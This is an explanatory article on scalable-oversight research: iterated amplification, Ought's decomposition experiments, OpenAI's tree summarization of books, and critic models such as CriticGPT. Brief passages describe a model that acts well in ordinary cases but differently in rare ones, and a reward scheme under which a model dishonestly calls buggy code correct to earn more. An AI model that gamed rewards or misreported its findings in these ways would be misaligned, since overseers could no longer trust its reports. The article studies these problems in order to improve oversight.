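If X can already handle 20 applications of σ, H asks it for σ^20(7). If the answer is 31, H then asks for σ^20(31), which equals σ^40(7). To get σ^41(7), H looks up one more application. X then trains on the results and learns to give σ^40(7) directly.

In the first doubling, H computes the second and third powers of σ without help from X. Once X has learned those, the next doubling covers powers 4 to 7, and later ones reach 15, 31 and 63. Five doublings therefore cover every power in the experiment, and a sixth would reach σ^64. With distillation, H needs two answers from X and one look-up, however high the power, whereas splitting σ^63 all the way down without it would take 63 separate look-ups.

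Because X imitates the combined system, it is always slightly less accurate than that system. The combined system is also slightly less accurate at each level of difficulty than X is at the level below, because it needs several of X's answers to be right at once. If X gets σ^20 right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, H can combine two of its answers to get σ^40 right about 98% of the time. These losses can accumulate over many rounds.

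### The five tasks and their results

Christiano and colleagues ran the method on five tasks of this kind. A hand-written program took the role of H and split the questions by fixed rules.

| Task | What X has to answer | How the program splits the question | Requests to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where x ends up after k applications of σ | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
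| Sequential assignments | The value of one of 64 variables, many defined by two others | Ask for the two others, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all binary strings that fit a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\* | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | The label belonging to the cluster that contains x | Find a point on the way to the labeled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
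| Shortest path | The distance from x to y in a network of 64 points | Find the first stop on the way, ask for the distance from there and add 1 | 24,000 |

The shortest-path program divides the work and also runs a small search. To find the first stop, it takes one suggestion from X and a second from either X or a random choice among x's neighbors. If both are directly reachable, it uses X to estimate their distances and keeps the closer one. X's estimates therefore help improve X's suggestions, much as the network's estimates improve its moves in AlphaGo Zero.

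The researchers compared amplification with training the same kind of model directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks. It needed about twice as much computation per question and, at worst, modestly more training steps. Producing one answer takes between three and ten calls to X and H', but the system trains on each answer about ten times, so it needs to produce fewer of them.

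Direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Amplification called the hand-written program between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, roughly a thousandth as often. If a person had to supply the labels, amplification would be expensive but feasible, whereas direct training would be impossible. X still trained on a huge number of examples, but H' and X produced them without the program's help.

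Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, or whether a model could learn the messy ways people would do it. The rules for permutations are mathematical identities, so correct subanswers guarantee a correct answer. But a person who splits "Which transit plan is better?" into 20 smaller questions has no guarantee that perfect answers to all of them would answer the original question.

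The tasks were favorable in other ways too. When the program looked up a basic fact, such as where σ sends a single number, it received the correct answer, so each chain of reasoning ended in correct facts. Training began with problems of size 8 and moved to larger ones whenever X matched at least 85% of the answers in its training data. The questions were chosen so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to come up.

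Within these limits, the experiments showed that the loop can be stable. X learned the right answers even though its teacher kept changing and depended on X's own answers, with no final score to correct either of them.

### The ideal limit and what it assumes

*Factored Cognition*, by the nonprofit research group Ought, uses a thought experiment to illustrate where the process leads. A person has 15 minutes to answer a question, with up to 100 very fast copies of themselves as assistants, who also have 15 minutes each. If each assistant also has 100 assistants, the arrangement contains 10,101 people, who together can put in about 2,500 hours of thought, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes.

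If the tree continues forever, every person in it is in the same position, able to consult people who can consult others in turn. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". It is what X would become if it imitated the combined system perfectly, so that

X = Amplify^H(X)

HCH describes the answers a perfectly trained model would give, and nobody would ever assemble the people in it. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that reaching HCH would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training. A real model would fall short, but HCH is useful for asking what the method could achieve if training worked.

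How much HCH could do depends first on whether people can break hard tasks into easier ones. Hubinger points out that if some problems require flashes of insight that trees of people cannot reproduce, a model trained toward HCH will not solve those problems. Christiano and colleagues are more optimistic, partly because the copies of X only have to help a little. If ten copies working together do 10% better than one, X has something to learn. The copies can also work one after another, and unlike employees, they have no conflicting interests. Companies and other organizations often outperform individuals even though their members' interests conflict.

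The training questions must also cover the subquestions H will ask. A model may have practiced comparing transit plans but not forecasting the ridership of one bus line, which H will need. The original set of questions was broad enough in the 2018 tasks, but for real work the system's designers must anticipate H's subquestions and include them.

Finally, X has to imitate the combined system well enough that later rounds can build on it. How good the imitation has to be was one of the main points in a 2018 dispute between Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher.

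### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky doubted that many short efforts add up to deep understanding. His example was a series of workers who each exist for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that relies on calculus, which no worker has time to learn. They could still follow rules for passing symbols around, as clerks might carry out a computer program by hand, but then the thinking would happen in the program and none of the workers would understand it.

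Christiano thought this disagreement was about whether cognitive work can be decomposed, and he wanted to settle it by experiment. Inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time, so he proposed finding simple, concrete tasks on which the two of them expected different results.

The example also raises a problem about values. If well-meaning people each operate one part of a machine, the machine can still do harm, because none of them can recognize a harmful plan. Christiano agreed that harmless parts can make a harmful whole, but he argued that the harm must come from a process that optimizes for the wrong thing. One could start with weak agents that contain no such process and combine them in ways that add ability without introducing one. He conceded that if the workers ended up running a harmful optimization themselves, the method would face the same problem again.

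Yudkowsky also rejected the analogy with AlphaGo, whose search relies on a precise definition of winning. Suppose a Go network plays somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a limit. A second network could learn to produce immediately what the first produces after 100 steps, and then run for longer still. Repeating this makes the network faster but never takes it past the limit, because no outside result shows which moves win. Christiano agreed that amplification likewise cannot do better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has only a short time.

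For questions without a score, H supplies some of the correction that the rules supply in Go, provided that people who think longer tend to correct their mistakes. If they instead tend to become more confident in the same mistakes, more rounds will entrench them.

Yudkowsky saw an attraction in the plan's use of imitation. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube but hard to test that it does nothing else, such as secretly transmitting phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy person would do only what that person would have done. But imitating someone exactly can take more ability than outperforming them. Building a Go program whose play a scholar could not tell from that of the historical master Shusaku is harder than building one that beats him. Yudkowsky concluded that a model able to imitate people exactly would already be a dangerous superintelligence, and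 that a weaker model's imitation might lose the qualities that made the person trustworthy.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said the plan did not depend on it. He wanted a more capable overseer, a person working with AI helpers, to inspect the model's internal workings, and he wanted training methods that targeted its worst behavior. Imperfect imitations would then make many mistakes without pursuing aims of their own. He called both hard problems. Language models far below superintelligence have since learned to imitate a great deal of human writing, which weakens half of Yudkowsky's objection. The rest still holds, because a model can sound like a careful person in ordinary cases and act differently in a rare one.

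Yudkowsky also thought that one scheme for checking the imitations would need a million models where one would do. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would rule the method out and thought that even a tenfold one almost certainly would. He accepted most of the difficulties as real but thought that other approaches to AI safety would also have to solve them. Yudkowsky thought that together they made the plan unworkable without some further breakthrough.

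### Testing decomposition with people

Ought tried to gather the missing evidence through experiments with people in every role. The first, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving math problems by relay*, ran from September to November 2018. In it, 103 volunteer programmers worked on puzzles from the website Project Euler, which require both mathematics and code. Each had ten minutes before handing over their notes and code to someone who had not seen the problem.

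The volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while the researchers thought a single player would need between 20 and 90 minutes. The time was unevenly spread, and 15 of the problems had no more than five players each. The 41 people in the longest chain made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code remained at the end, probably because it was too hard to find in ten minutes.

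One participant recalled spending entire turns reading what others had tried. Players did best when a predecessor had left a job they could do without understanding the rest of the program, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. This fits the theory behind decomposition, but players often failed to create such jobs, and tracking down a bug usually required understanding the whole program. Goldhaber and Evans draw no firm conclusion, because the players were inexperienced and might have developed better strategies with practice. A relay is also a single chain, whereas HCH is a tree whose branches can work separately.

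Ought then moved from producing answers to judging them. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Splitting up any interesting task required an extremely large tree of subtasks. Judging an answer is often easier than producing one, and experts or models that can already answer a question might as well do so. Unlike demonstrations, judgments also show a model which of its imperfect attempts are better.

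In the new experiments, a judge had to work out what a music critic thought of an album while reading no more than 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other a plausible false one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and both experts answered each one. Another judge, under the same limits, then had to decide which answer to each question was honest, asking further questions if necessary. In debate, a related method, one judge usually sees the whole exchange.

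Judging needed large trees as well. One grew for more than two months, to 42 subquestions and 195 assignments for 22 people, without producing an answer to the original question. Ought had expected players to discover good strategies as they competed, but the ones they found often suited only this game. Ought concluded that a few people would have to work on strategies full time, and it had not yet shown that the method was reliable.

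The next experiment used smaller trees, with every argument laid out in advance. Ought (2020) had an expert read a Roger Ebert film review and make a clearly true or clearly false claim about it. The expert then built an argument for the claim from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations to undermine it. Other participants judged single steps without seeing the rest. The method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

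The final analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgments. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than guessing. After tuning, the method was right on 55% of claims when it used the claim alone, 65% when it added quotations and 69% when it used both subclaims and quotations. Judging every claim false would have been right 51% of the time. The rise from 65% to 69% is a difference of two claims, and the researchers chose the cutoffs for each version after seeing the data. Three other settings for the deepest trees gave 67%, 59% and 55%.

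Participants disagreed widely about individual steps, which is especially harmful when every step has to pass. If judges accept each sound step 90% of the time, independently of the others, an argument with four sound steps passes only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. The deepest trees had 4.2 steps on average. A more lenient cutoff accepts more true claims, but also more false ones.

Some failures came from decomposition itself. Quotations mentioning "rich kids" and "slumming brats" seemed to support a false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The full review showed that the characters were immature adults, but the evidence was scattered across the text and no short quotation could convey it. Another review praised a film by describing a character's miserable day at length, without any single sentence saying that the film was good. Ought expected larger trees and written rebuttals to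 help with such cases, but ended the experiments and turned to building a forecasting tool before testing this.

These results show that untrained people find it hard to split up even modest tasks, and that their errors can cancel out what they gain by splitting. Nobody in these experiments had AI help, so the results are weaker evidence of what practiced people could do with capable AI helpers, and they do not settle the dispute.

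### Models that do the splitting

A model can also learn to break questions into subquestions. In 2019, Ought trained the language model GPT-2 to do this, look up the answers on Google and combine them. The system correctly answered about 30% of a set of multi-step factual questions. On estimation questions, such as how many cells a tiny frog has, the model matched a person's way of splitting the problem only 15% of the time. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that the approach might work.

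Later systems leave the person out. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes models that handle long texts by calling models on parts of them. The paper collected 2,250 records of a 480-billion-parameter model working this way, filtered them and trained an eight-billion-parameter model on the rest. The small model improved substantially after 48 hours of training on one chip. It learned to make the recursive calls itself, whereas X in the 2018 experiments learned to answer without splitting questions into parts.

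*Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains a single model to split a task, solve the pieces and evaluate the results, and finds that each ability needs its own training signal. An earlier method rewarded each copy of the model only for whether its part succeeded, which gives little information about whether the split was good. The newer method scores each part by a trained set of criteria and rewards good splits directly. The 2018 experiments did not need a way to evaluate splits, because the hand-written program's rules were correct from the start.

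## Summarizing books that the raters have not read

Christiano and colleagues had trained models with a program in place of a person, and Ought had tested people without training a model on their answers. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) describes an experiment that involved both people and model training. Paid labelers trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarize whole novels that the labelers had not read. OpenAI called it the first large-scale empirical work on scaling alignment techniques, which are methods for making models act as people intend.

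Book summaries suit such a test because people can judge them, but only slowly. The labelers took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it. *BookSum* (2021), a collection of books and summaries for testing models, used human judges to rate relevance and factual accuracy only for summaries of single paragraphs, because chapters and books were too long to read. GPT-3 could take in at most 2,048 tokens (word fragments) at a time, or roughly 1,500 words, while the books used for training averaged more than 100,000 words.

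### A tree of summaries

A program first cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens, and the model summarizes each one in at most 128 tokens. The program then joins 10 to 13 neighboring summaries into a new text for the model to summarize, and this repeats until one summary is left. An average book has about 200 passages, 20 summaries on the next level, a few above those and one at the top. Dynamically Typed's *OpenAI Summarizing Books* reports that the 25,433 words of *Romeo and Juliet* shrink to 5,809 in 72 summaries, then to 692 in seven, and finally to one summary of 116 words.

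At each step the model's input also includes the end of what it has already written on that level, which gives it a rough idea of what came before but no information about what comes later.

Labelers worked on one step at a time. At the bottom of the tree they read a passage from the book, and higher up they read the model's summaries. As in OpenAI's work with Reddit posts, they wrote some summaries for the model to imitate and compared pairs of summaries to supply the reward for reinforcement learning. Their instructions were to judge how well each summary used its length, so that they would not simply favor longer ones.

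Reading and summarizing a whole book took over 50 times as long as one of these small tasks. But a labeler needed about 6.5 minutes to read and summarize a passage, so writing all 200 passage summaries for one book would take almost 22 hours, longer than reading the book and summarizing it directly. The method saves time because labelers only have to work on a sample of passages, and the model can apply what it learns from them to all the others.

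One model handled every level of the tree, and it received a separate reward for each step. If a poor passage summary spoiled the final result, the model received no extra penalty. The trained model still works through the whole tree for each new book, unlike the learner in the 2018 experiments, which answered directly. The researchers did not try to distill the tree into a single step. That would have required a model that could read far more text at once, and it would have saved little computation, since most of the computation happens at the bottom level.

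### Scores from people who had read the books

For the final test, the researchers chose 40 popular books from 2020, too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two labelers read each book, wrote a summary, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. This took each labeler 13 hours per book, or more than 1,000 hours in total.

Summaries written by human readers scored about 6 on average. The best model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 6 on about 5% of its summaries and 5 on about 15%, so most of them scored 4 or lower.

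Reinforcement learning did better than imitation alone, by a large margin for models with 175 billion parameters and a smaller one for those with six billion. But the models trained with reinforcement learning had also seen more data, so the researchers ran a fairer test with the smaller model on passages from the openings of books. Reinforcement learning with 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons only matched imitation of 10,000 demonstrations, but with 10,000 of each it clearly beat imitation of 20,000.

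Comparisons were also quicker to collect, at about 1.8 minutes each, because a labeler could read a passage once and compare three summaries of it. At these speeds, 20,000 demonstrations take about 2,170 hours, while 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons take about 1,380. The model also learned more from comparisons than from demonstrations, but only once it could already write reasonable summaries.

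Labels from the upper levels of the tree added little. The first subtree of each book consists of the opening 10 to 13 passages, about a twentieth of the book, and the summary that joins them. Models trained only on these first subtrees summarized whole books about as well as models trained on all levels. The last large model trained on full trees was noticeably worse than the one before it.

The researchers had no good explanation for that decline and could not rule out a bug. The upper levels may have helped so little because the summaries labelers had to read got worse toward the top, and labelers agreed with each other less when those summaries were incoherent. Another possible reason is that only about a third of the reinforcement learning tasks involved passages, although passages make up most of the tree.

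This result makes the experiment a weaker test of amplification. Labelers depended most on the model's help near the top of the tree, and training on their judgments there did not measurably improve the model. Most of its ability to summarize summaries seems to have carried over from summarizing short passages.

### Details that disappear on the way up

In a typical tree, a detail has to survive four rounds of summarizing to appear in the final summary. If each round keeps an important detail 80% of the time, 0.8⁴, or 41%, of such details reach the final summary. Later rounds can't recover the rest, because the model is no longer given the book's text.

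A summarizer often can't tell early in a book what will matter later. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter, and a growing resentment between two characters may show only in signs too small to include in the summary of any one passage. The ordinary final summaries gave correct answers to 10 of 100 questions about books and film scripts. When the researchers reran the whole tree of summaries for each question and included the question at every step, the results gave correct answers to 29. The researchers graded these answers themselves, and many questions seemed to belong to a different text. Still, the model kept far more of the relevant material when it had the question.

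Missing context also led the model to make false statements. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand for a dance. The passage alone doesn't make clear that the request is for a dance, so the model wrote that the character received a marriage proposal.

Labelers at higher levels had no way to catch such mistakes. They were told to judge each summary only against the text the model had received, so a chapter summary that repeated the false proposal would count as accurate. The reward measured faithfulness to the summaries below, which can drift further from the book with every level. The researchers would have preferred to let labelers check the book when the summaries seemed confusing, but they chose the simpler design because their models could read so little text and checking would have complicated the labelers' work.

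Many final summaries read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency. The model also confused characters. The novel *In an Instant* follows Finn, who dies in a car crash and watches over her family and friends as a ghost. In one summary, which readers rated a 2, the crash kills Finn's best friend, Mo, who then appears at a wedding.

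More training at the top of the tree might have made the summaries more coherent, but it was difficult. Whenever the researchers retrained the model, it wrote different passage summaries, so at the levels above it had to summarize texts unlike those it had practiced on. This problem is worst near the top, where changes from all the lower levels add up. The researchers therefore trained from the bottom upward and moved on when the lower summaries looked good enough. They did not measure how large the problem was, and the changes often helped, since further training on passages usually improved the summaries one level up.

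### Useful supervision, but no better than a reader

The experiment succeeded as a way of supervising a model. Labelers could give useful feedback in a few minutes on part of a task that would otherwise have taken them more than a day. A model that could process about 1,500 words at a time learned from this feedback to write plausible summaries of entire books.

The model did not surpass its teachers, however. OpenAI's earlier model had beaten the summaries that Reddit users wrote of their own posts, but many of those summaries were poor. This model's summaries were usually worse than those by paid readers who had finished the book. The researchers also did not compare their method with one in which labelers judged whole books. They estimated that the time needed for 100,000 labels would have been enough to summarize at most 2,000 books, and they thought simple training on whole books would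 probably have been infeasible.

The labelers also could not have judged how far the summaries fell short of those written by someone who had read the book. The researchers had people read the books, and found that the full-book summaries scored lower than the summaries from any individual step. On a task too large for anyone to judge as a whole, people could score every step highly without noticing that the final result was poor.

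### Models that read the whole book

Many newer models can take in an entire novel at once, so they can summarize it without a tree. People still need a lot of time to check the summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (Ou and Lapata, 2025) cites a cost of $200 to $250 per book for checking the claims in summaries. This pays for ten hours of work, not including the time to read the book.

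People still wrote better summaries than the leading models of spring 2026. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, compared human-written summaries with summaries by five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The texts being summarized ranged from Chinese web novels to European laws. Human raters who did not know the source of each summary preferred the human-written one to a given model's between 66% and 90% of the time.

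On a scale from 1 to 5, the human summaries of a sample of the web novels scored 0.40 points higher than the models' average for informativeness and 0.34 higher for faithfulness. The models scored 0.10 higher for coherence, which had been a major weakness of OpenAI's 2021 model. Across all the material, asking the models to check and revise their drafts narrowed the human lead in content only slightly. Liu and colleagues used general-purpose models that were not specially trained to summarize, and newer or specialized models may do better.

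A model that can read everything may still use some parts more than others. *Attention Flows* (Hicke, Hamilton et al., 2026) collected summaries of 150 novels from nine models and from Wikipedia, and used another model to match each sentence to the chapters it described. The Wikipedia summaries left out 22% of chapters. GPT-5.4 left out 17% and the smaller models up to 45%, averaged over runs with the book's text and runs with only its title and author. The Wikipedia summaries covered the novels fairly evenly, while most models concentrated on the ending, more so when they had the full text and as model size increased. In 2021, by contrast, OpenAI's labelers had noticed a focus on earlier material.

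For one model with nine billion parameters, Hicke and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much the model draws on each part of its input. At least 86% of the time, a sentence in the summary of a 17-chapter novel described the chapter that received the most attention for that sentence. For a 51-chapter novel, this fell to between 25% and 33%. They checked only four novels, but the result suggests the model had more trouble finding the right chapter in a longer book.

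Famous books are a poor test of reading, because a model may already know the plot. When OpenAI's researchers gave characters in a Harry Potter book new names, the model still turned "you-know-who" into Voldemort. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarized 25 well-known books both from memory and from the full text. AI judges usually preferred the summaries based on the text, but for *Ulysses*, *Hamlet* and a few other works they often preferred the ones from memory.

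### Going back to the source

Ou and Lapata tested a way to reduce the information lost in the tree. They had Llama 3.1, an open model, build summaries in much the same way without further training, but gave it key sentences from the book each time it merged summaries. For one novel, 72.7% of the claims in the resulting summary were correct, compared with 59.1% for the ordinary tree. These percentages are consistent with summaries of about 22 claims, so the difference would be only three claims. Summaries made with the added sentences also scored higher in an automatic comparison with expert-written summaries of 194 books (45.6 against 42.2).

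The model also needed its own summaries. When it worked only from the book's sentences after the first level, just 48.8% of its claims were correct and the score fell to 23.5. The excerpts contained too much casual dialogue and scene description, so the model failed to follow the main events.

The method in *Recursive Language Models* keeps the whole text outside the model and lets the model write code to search it and to call itself on parts of it. The model can go back and look for a detail that turns out to matter later. The main comparison is with compaction, in which a model summarizes what it has read so far to make room for more. With GPT-5, the recursive method outperformed compaction by a median of 26% across the tests.

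*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a version in which each call works in its own context and returns only an answer. The calling model still receives a short result instead of the full text, as in OpenAI's tree. But because it chose the question, the answer is more likely to contain what it needs.

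## Code review by people with an AI critic

OpenAI's labelers could judge a book summary only a piece at a time. A model can also help people judge a complete answer by listing possible flaws for them to check. A model trained to do this is called a critic. Critics rely on the generation-verification gap, since checking a reported flaw is usually easier than finding it.

### Critics for summaries

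At OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to write critiques by imitating people (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*). Labelers wrote summaries of one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting, and critiques of a model's summaries. The model learned to write both.

In the main test, labelers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Those who saw eight critiques from the model found about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time per summary. They criticized 78% of the model's summaries and gave an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, while unaided labelers criticized 54% and gave an average rating of 5.6.

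Some of the extra flaws that labelers listed with the critic's help may not have been real. To check, the researchers had some labelers write misleading summaries, each with a subtle flaw, and record the flaw. Other labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critic. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unaided critiques valid and 71% of the assisted ones, so the critic helped labelers list more flaws without making their critiques noticeably less accurate.

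The model's own critiques were still much less helpful than the ones people wrote. Saunders and colleagues suspected that models could often detect a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw, and they found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models.

### Training on inserted bugs

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to computer code and replaced imitation with RLHF. Its critic, CriticGPT, is a model from the GPT-4 family. Given a request and the program ChatGPT wrote in response, CriticGPT quotes pieces of the code and comments on them.

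Ranking critiques is difficult when nobody knows what is wrong with the program. A critique may make an obscure claim that the rater can't verify, or miss a serious bug that the rater has missed too. Many programs contain no serious bug, and raters may then rank the critiques by style.

OpenAI's solution was to have contractors put the bugs in themselves:

1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had just caught it in someone else's code.
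2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
3. The contractor compares three model-written critiques and their own description. They rate whether each one mentions the bug, whether it includes trivial complaints or invented problems, and how good it is overall.
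4. As in ordinary RLHF, OpenAI trains a reward model on the overall ratings and then trains the critic to score well with it.

Because the contractor inserted the bug, they can rank the critiques just by checking whether each one mentions it. Inserting a bug is much easier than finding one in unfamiliar code, so contractors can supply labels for bugs that they would miss as reviewers. A critic trained on these labels can therefore become better than the contractors at finding bugs.

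Contractors agreed with each other more when ranking critiques of code with a known inserted bug than when ranking critiques of ordinary low-rated code. Critics trained only on unmodified code did far worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because the inconsistent rankings produced a poor reward model.

The drawback is that the bugs people insert deliberately differ from ChatGPT's own mistakes. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch, and CriticGPT learned not to mention kinds of error that were rare among them. The researchers therefore also tested it on natural errors that contractors had noticed during ordinary labeling. These are more realistic but probably too easy, because a person had already found each one.

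### The critic compared with contractors

For comparison, contractors who labeled data for ChatGPT reviewed the same kinds of programs. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code and consult manuals.

Other contractors then compared the reviews without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring errors and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the inserted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute the human reviewers' lower performance mainly to their shorter reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge of particular programming libraries. They think some people could surely have beaten the models, but OpenAI used the judgments of these reviewers for training.

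Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors did, so part of the advantage did not depend on training a critic. To estimate how much the training added, the researchers compared models of different sizes and extended the trend. By this rough extrapolation, a model without critic training would need about 30 times as much pretraining computation to miss as few inserted bugs as CriticGPT. The estimate applies to the kind of bug that CriticGPT had practiced on.

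The critic was useful outside programming too. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of these cases they said it had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated supposedly flawless answers without a critique, they found such a problem only 6% of the time. Some of the difference may come from contractors accepting critiques that described nonexistent problems.

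In a test where the correct answer was known, critiques from an early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors choose between two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem. Only one solution passed all the tests, and the contractors had 20 minutes to pick it without running any code. The researchers had sampled many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but provided only one critique per solution, and they suspect this imbalance is why the critiques didn't help.

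### What people added to the critic

In the team experiment, contractors started from a review that CriticGPT had filled in. They could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. Raters preferred the team's reviews to those of unaided people 60.4% of the time. They preferred CriticGPT's unedited reviews to those of unaided people 62.8% of the time, a difference within the margin of error.

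The teams wrote substantially more comprehensive reviews than people alone, but no more comprehensive than the critic alone. They reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic, though more than people alone. Adding a person to the critic made the reviews more precise but didn't uncover additional bugs. This is consistent with the contractors often deleting the critic's comments but less often adding new ones.

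Whether this counts as complementarity depends on the measure. The team did not beat both the person alone and the critic alone at finding bugs, or at avoiding false reports. But it balanced the two goals better than the critic did at any of its settings.

People may add little to an AI's review because they look mostly where its comments point. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small programs with planted problems, either unaided or starting from a review by GPT-4. The developers given GPT-4's review kept 89% of the problems it reported and focused mostly on the places it had flagged. They found more minor problems than unaided reviewers, but not more major ones, and they saved no time. Even a review that listed every planted problem didn't make developers faster, because they still had to understand and check each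 comment.

If people only remove false comments from the critic's reviews, the edited reviews contain no bugs the critic missed. A new critic trained on those reviews could learn to raise fewer false alarms, but it would have to learn to find new bugs from other data, such as bugs that contractors inserted.

### Real bugs and false alarms

A review's precision is the share of its reported bugs that are real, and its recall is the share of real bugs that it reports. If a program has five bugs and a review lists ten, four of them real, its precision is 40% and its recall is 80%. Longer lists tend to raise recall and lower precision. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

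OpenAI adjusted the balance with a search over possible critiques. A program makes the critic start a comment by quoting some of the code, samples four ways to continue, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest and extends those. Four rounds of this produce 28 critiques. The program then picks the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + m × number of quoted passages

where m sets how much length counts. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.0 and one with four comments has a score of 0.4. If m is 0.2, the short critique wins by 1.4 to 1.2. If m is 0.5, the long one wins by 2.4 to 2.0. The same critic can therefore produce cautious or exhaustive reviews without retraining.

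OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (McAleese et al., 2024) does not establish which setting would produce the best training data, because collecting labels and training a model separately for each setting was too expensive. False alarms do some harm because contractors sometimes make labeling mistakes after seeing invented bugs, as the paper acknowledges.

False alarms matter more when most code is correct. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), when AI reviewers had to explain and fix what they rejected, they accepted only 0.8% of buggy programs but wrongly rejected 16% of correct ones. If 10 of 100 programs are buggy, such a reviewer rejects nearly all 10 along with about 14 correct ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes.

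### Whether the assisted reviews trained a better model

McAleese and colleagues did not train a code-writing model on the assisted reviews. They assume that if contractors catch more bugs, their labels will produce a better model. They say the ideal test would train one model on labels from people with the critic and another on labels from people without it, then compare their code, but they considered this too expensive. They also say the assumption might fail because a critic can remove some human biases but introduce others, and RLHF may suffer if many labels share the same bias.

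The experiment therefore shows that RLHF can produce a critic that outperforms the people who rated its critiques, and that the critic helps people write fuller reviews. It does not show that those reviews lead to a model that writes better code. OpenAI announced in June 2024 that it was beginning to build similar critics into its labeling process.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, late 2025) describes a different arrangement at OpenAI, which relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code. These checks can use extra information about the task, and they are designed to catch as many mistakes as possible, even if that means more false alarms. False alarms do less harm here because nobody has to read the checks' output, although a model that learns to satisfy an oversensitive checker may start writing overly cautious code. The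 account does not compare models trained with and without such checks, or with and without people using a critic.

### Newer ways to train a reviewer

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could learn to insert the bugs, which might make the bugs more like the mistakes models make. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent inserts bugs and another tries to repair them. The agent that inserts bugs gets the highest reward when only a few repair attempts succeed, which discourages both trivial and impossible bugs. This method trains a model to fix bugs but doesn't produce a critique for a person to read.

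For short functions, a program can also check whether a reported bug is real. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes 7,358 bugs made by automatically changing one spot in a correct function, for example by swapping a comparison. The model must either call a function correct or give an input on which it fails. A program runs that input through the original function and the one under review, and if the results differ, the model earns a reward of r. The model earns 0.3 for calling a function correct, whether or not it is, and nothing for a failed attempt to show a bug.

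If r is 1, the model should offer an input only when that input has more than a 30% chance of exposing a bug. This discourages false alarms but can also reward dishonesty. A model that is certain a bug exists, but has only a 20% chance of finding an input that exposes it, gets more reward by calling the function correct.

A project's history offers more realistic bugs. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, took bugs that developers had later fixed, traced each one back to the change that introduced it and trained a model to find it there. They wanted to improve a standard combination of precision P and recall R:

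F = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

With β = 1, which weights precision and recall equally, early versions of the model flagged many harmless changes. The researchers then set β to 0.5, which favors precision. At that setting, a model with 60% precision and 20% recall scores 0.43, while one with 20% precision and 60% recall scores 0.23.

The formula applies to averages over many programs, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, so they approximated it by ½P + R. This reward gives recall more weight than precision, even though the goal favors precision. The weights suit a model whose recall starts at about a third of its precision, because at that point an extra point of recall raises F more than an extra point of precision does. On a change without known bugs, a model gets the full reward of 1.5 if it reports nothing and zero if it reports anything.

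Before training, the model trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 0.09 on held-out examples of the same kind, and after training it matched Opus. On bugs from the developers' own company, its gap with Opus shrank from 0.49 to 0.29.

### AI reviewers in use

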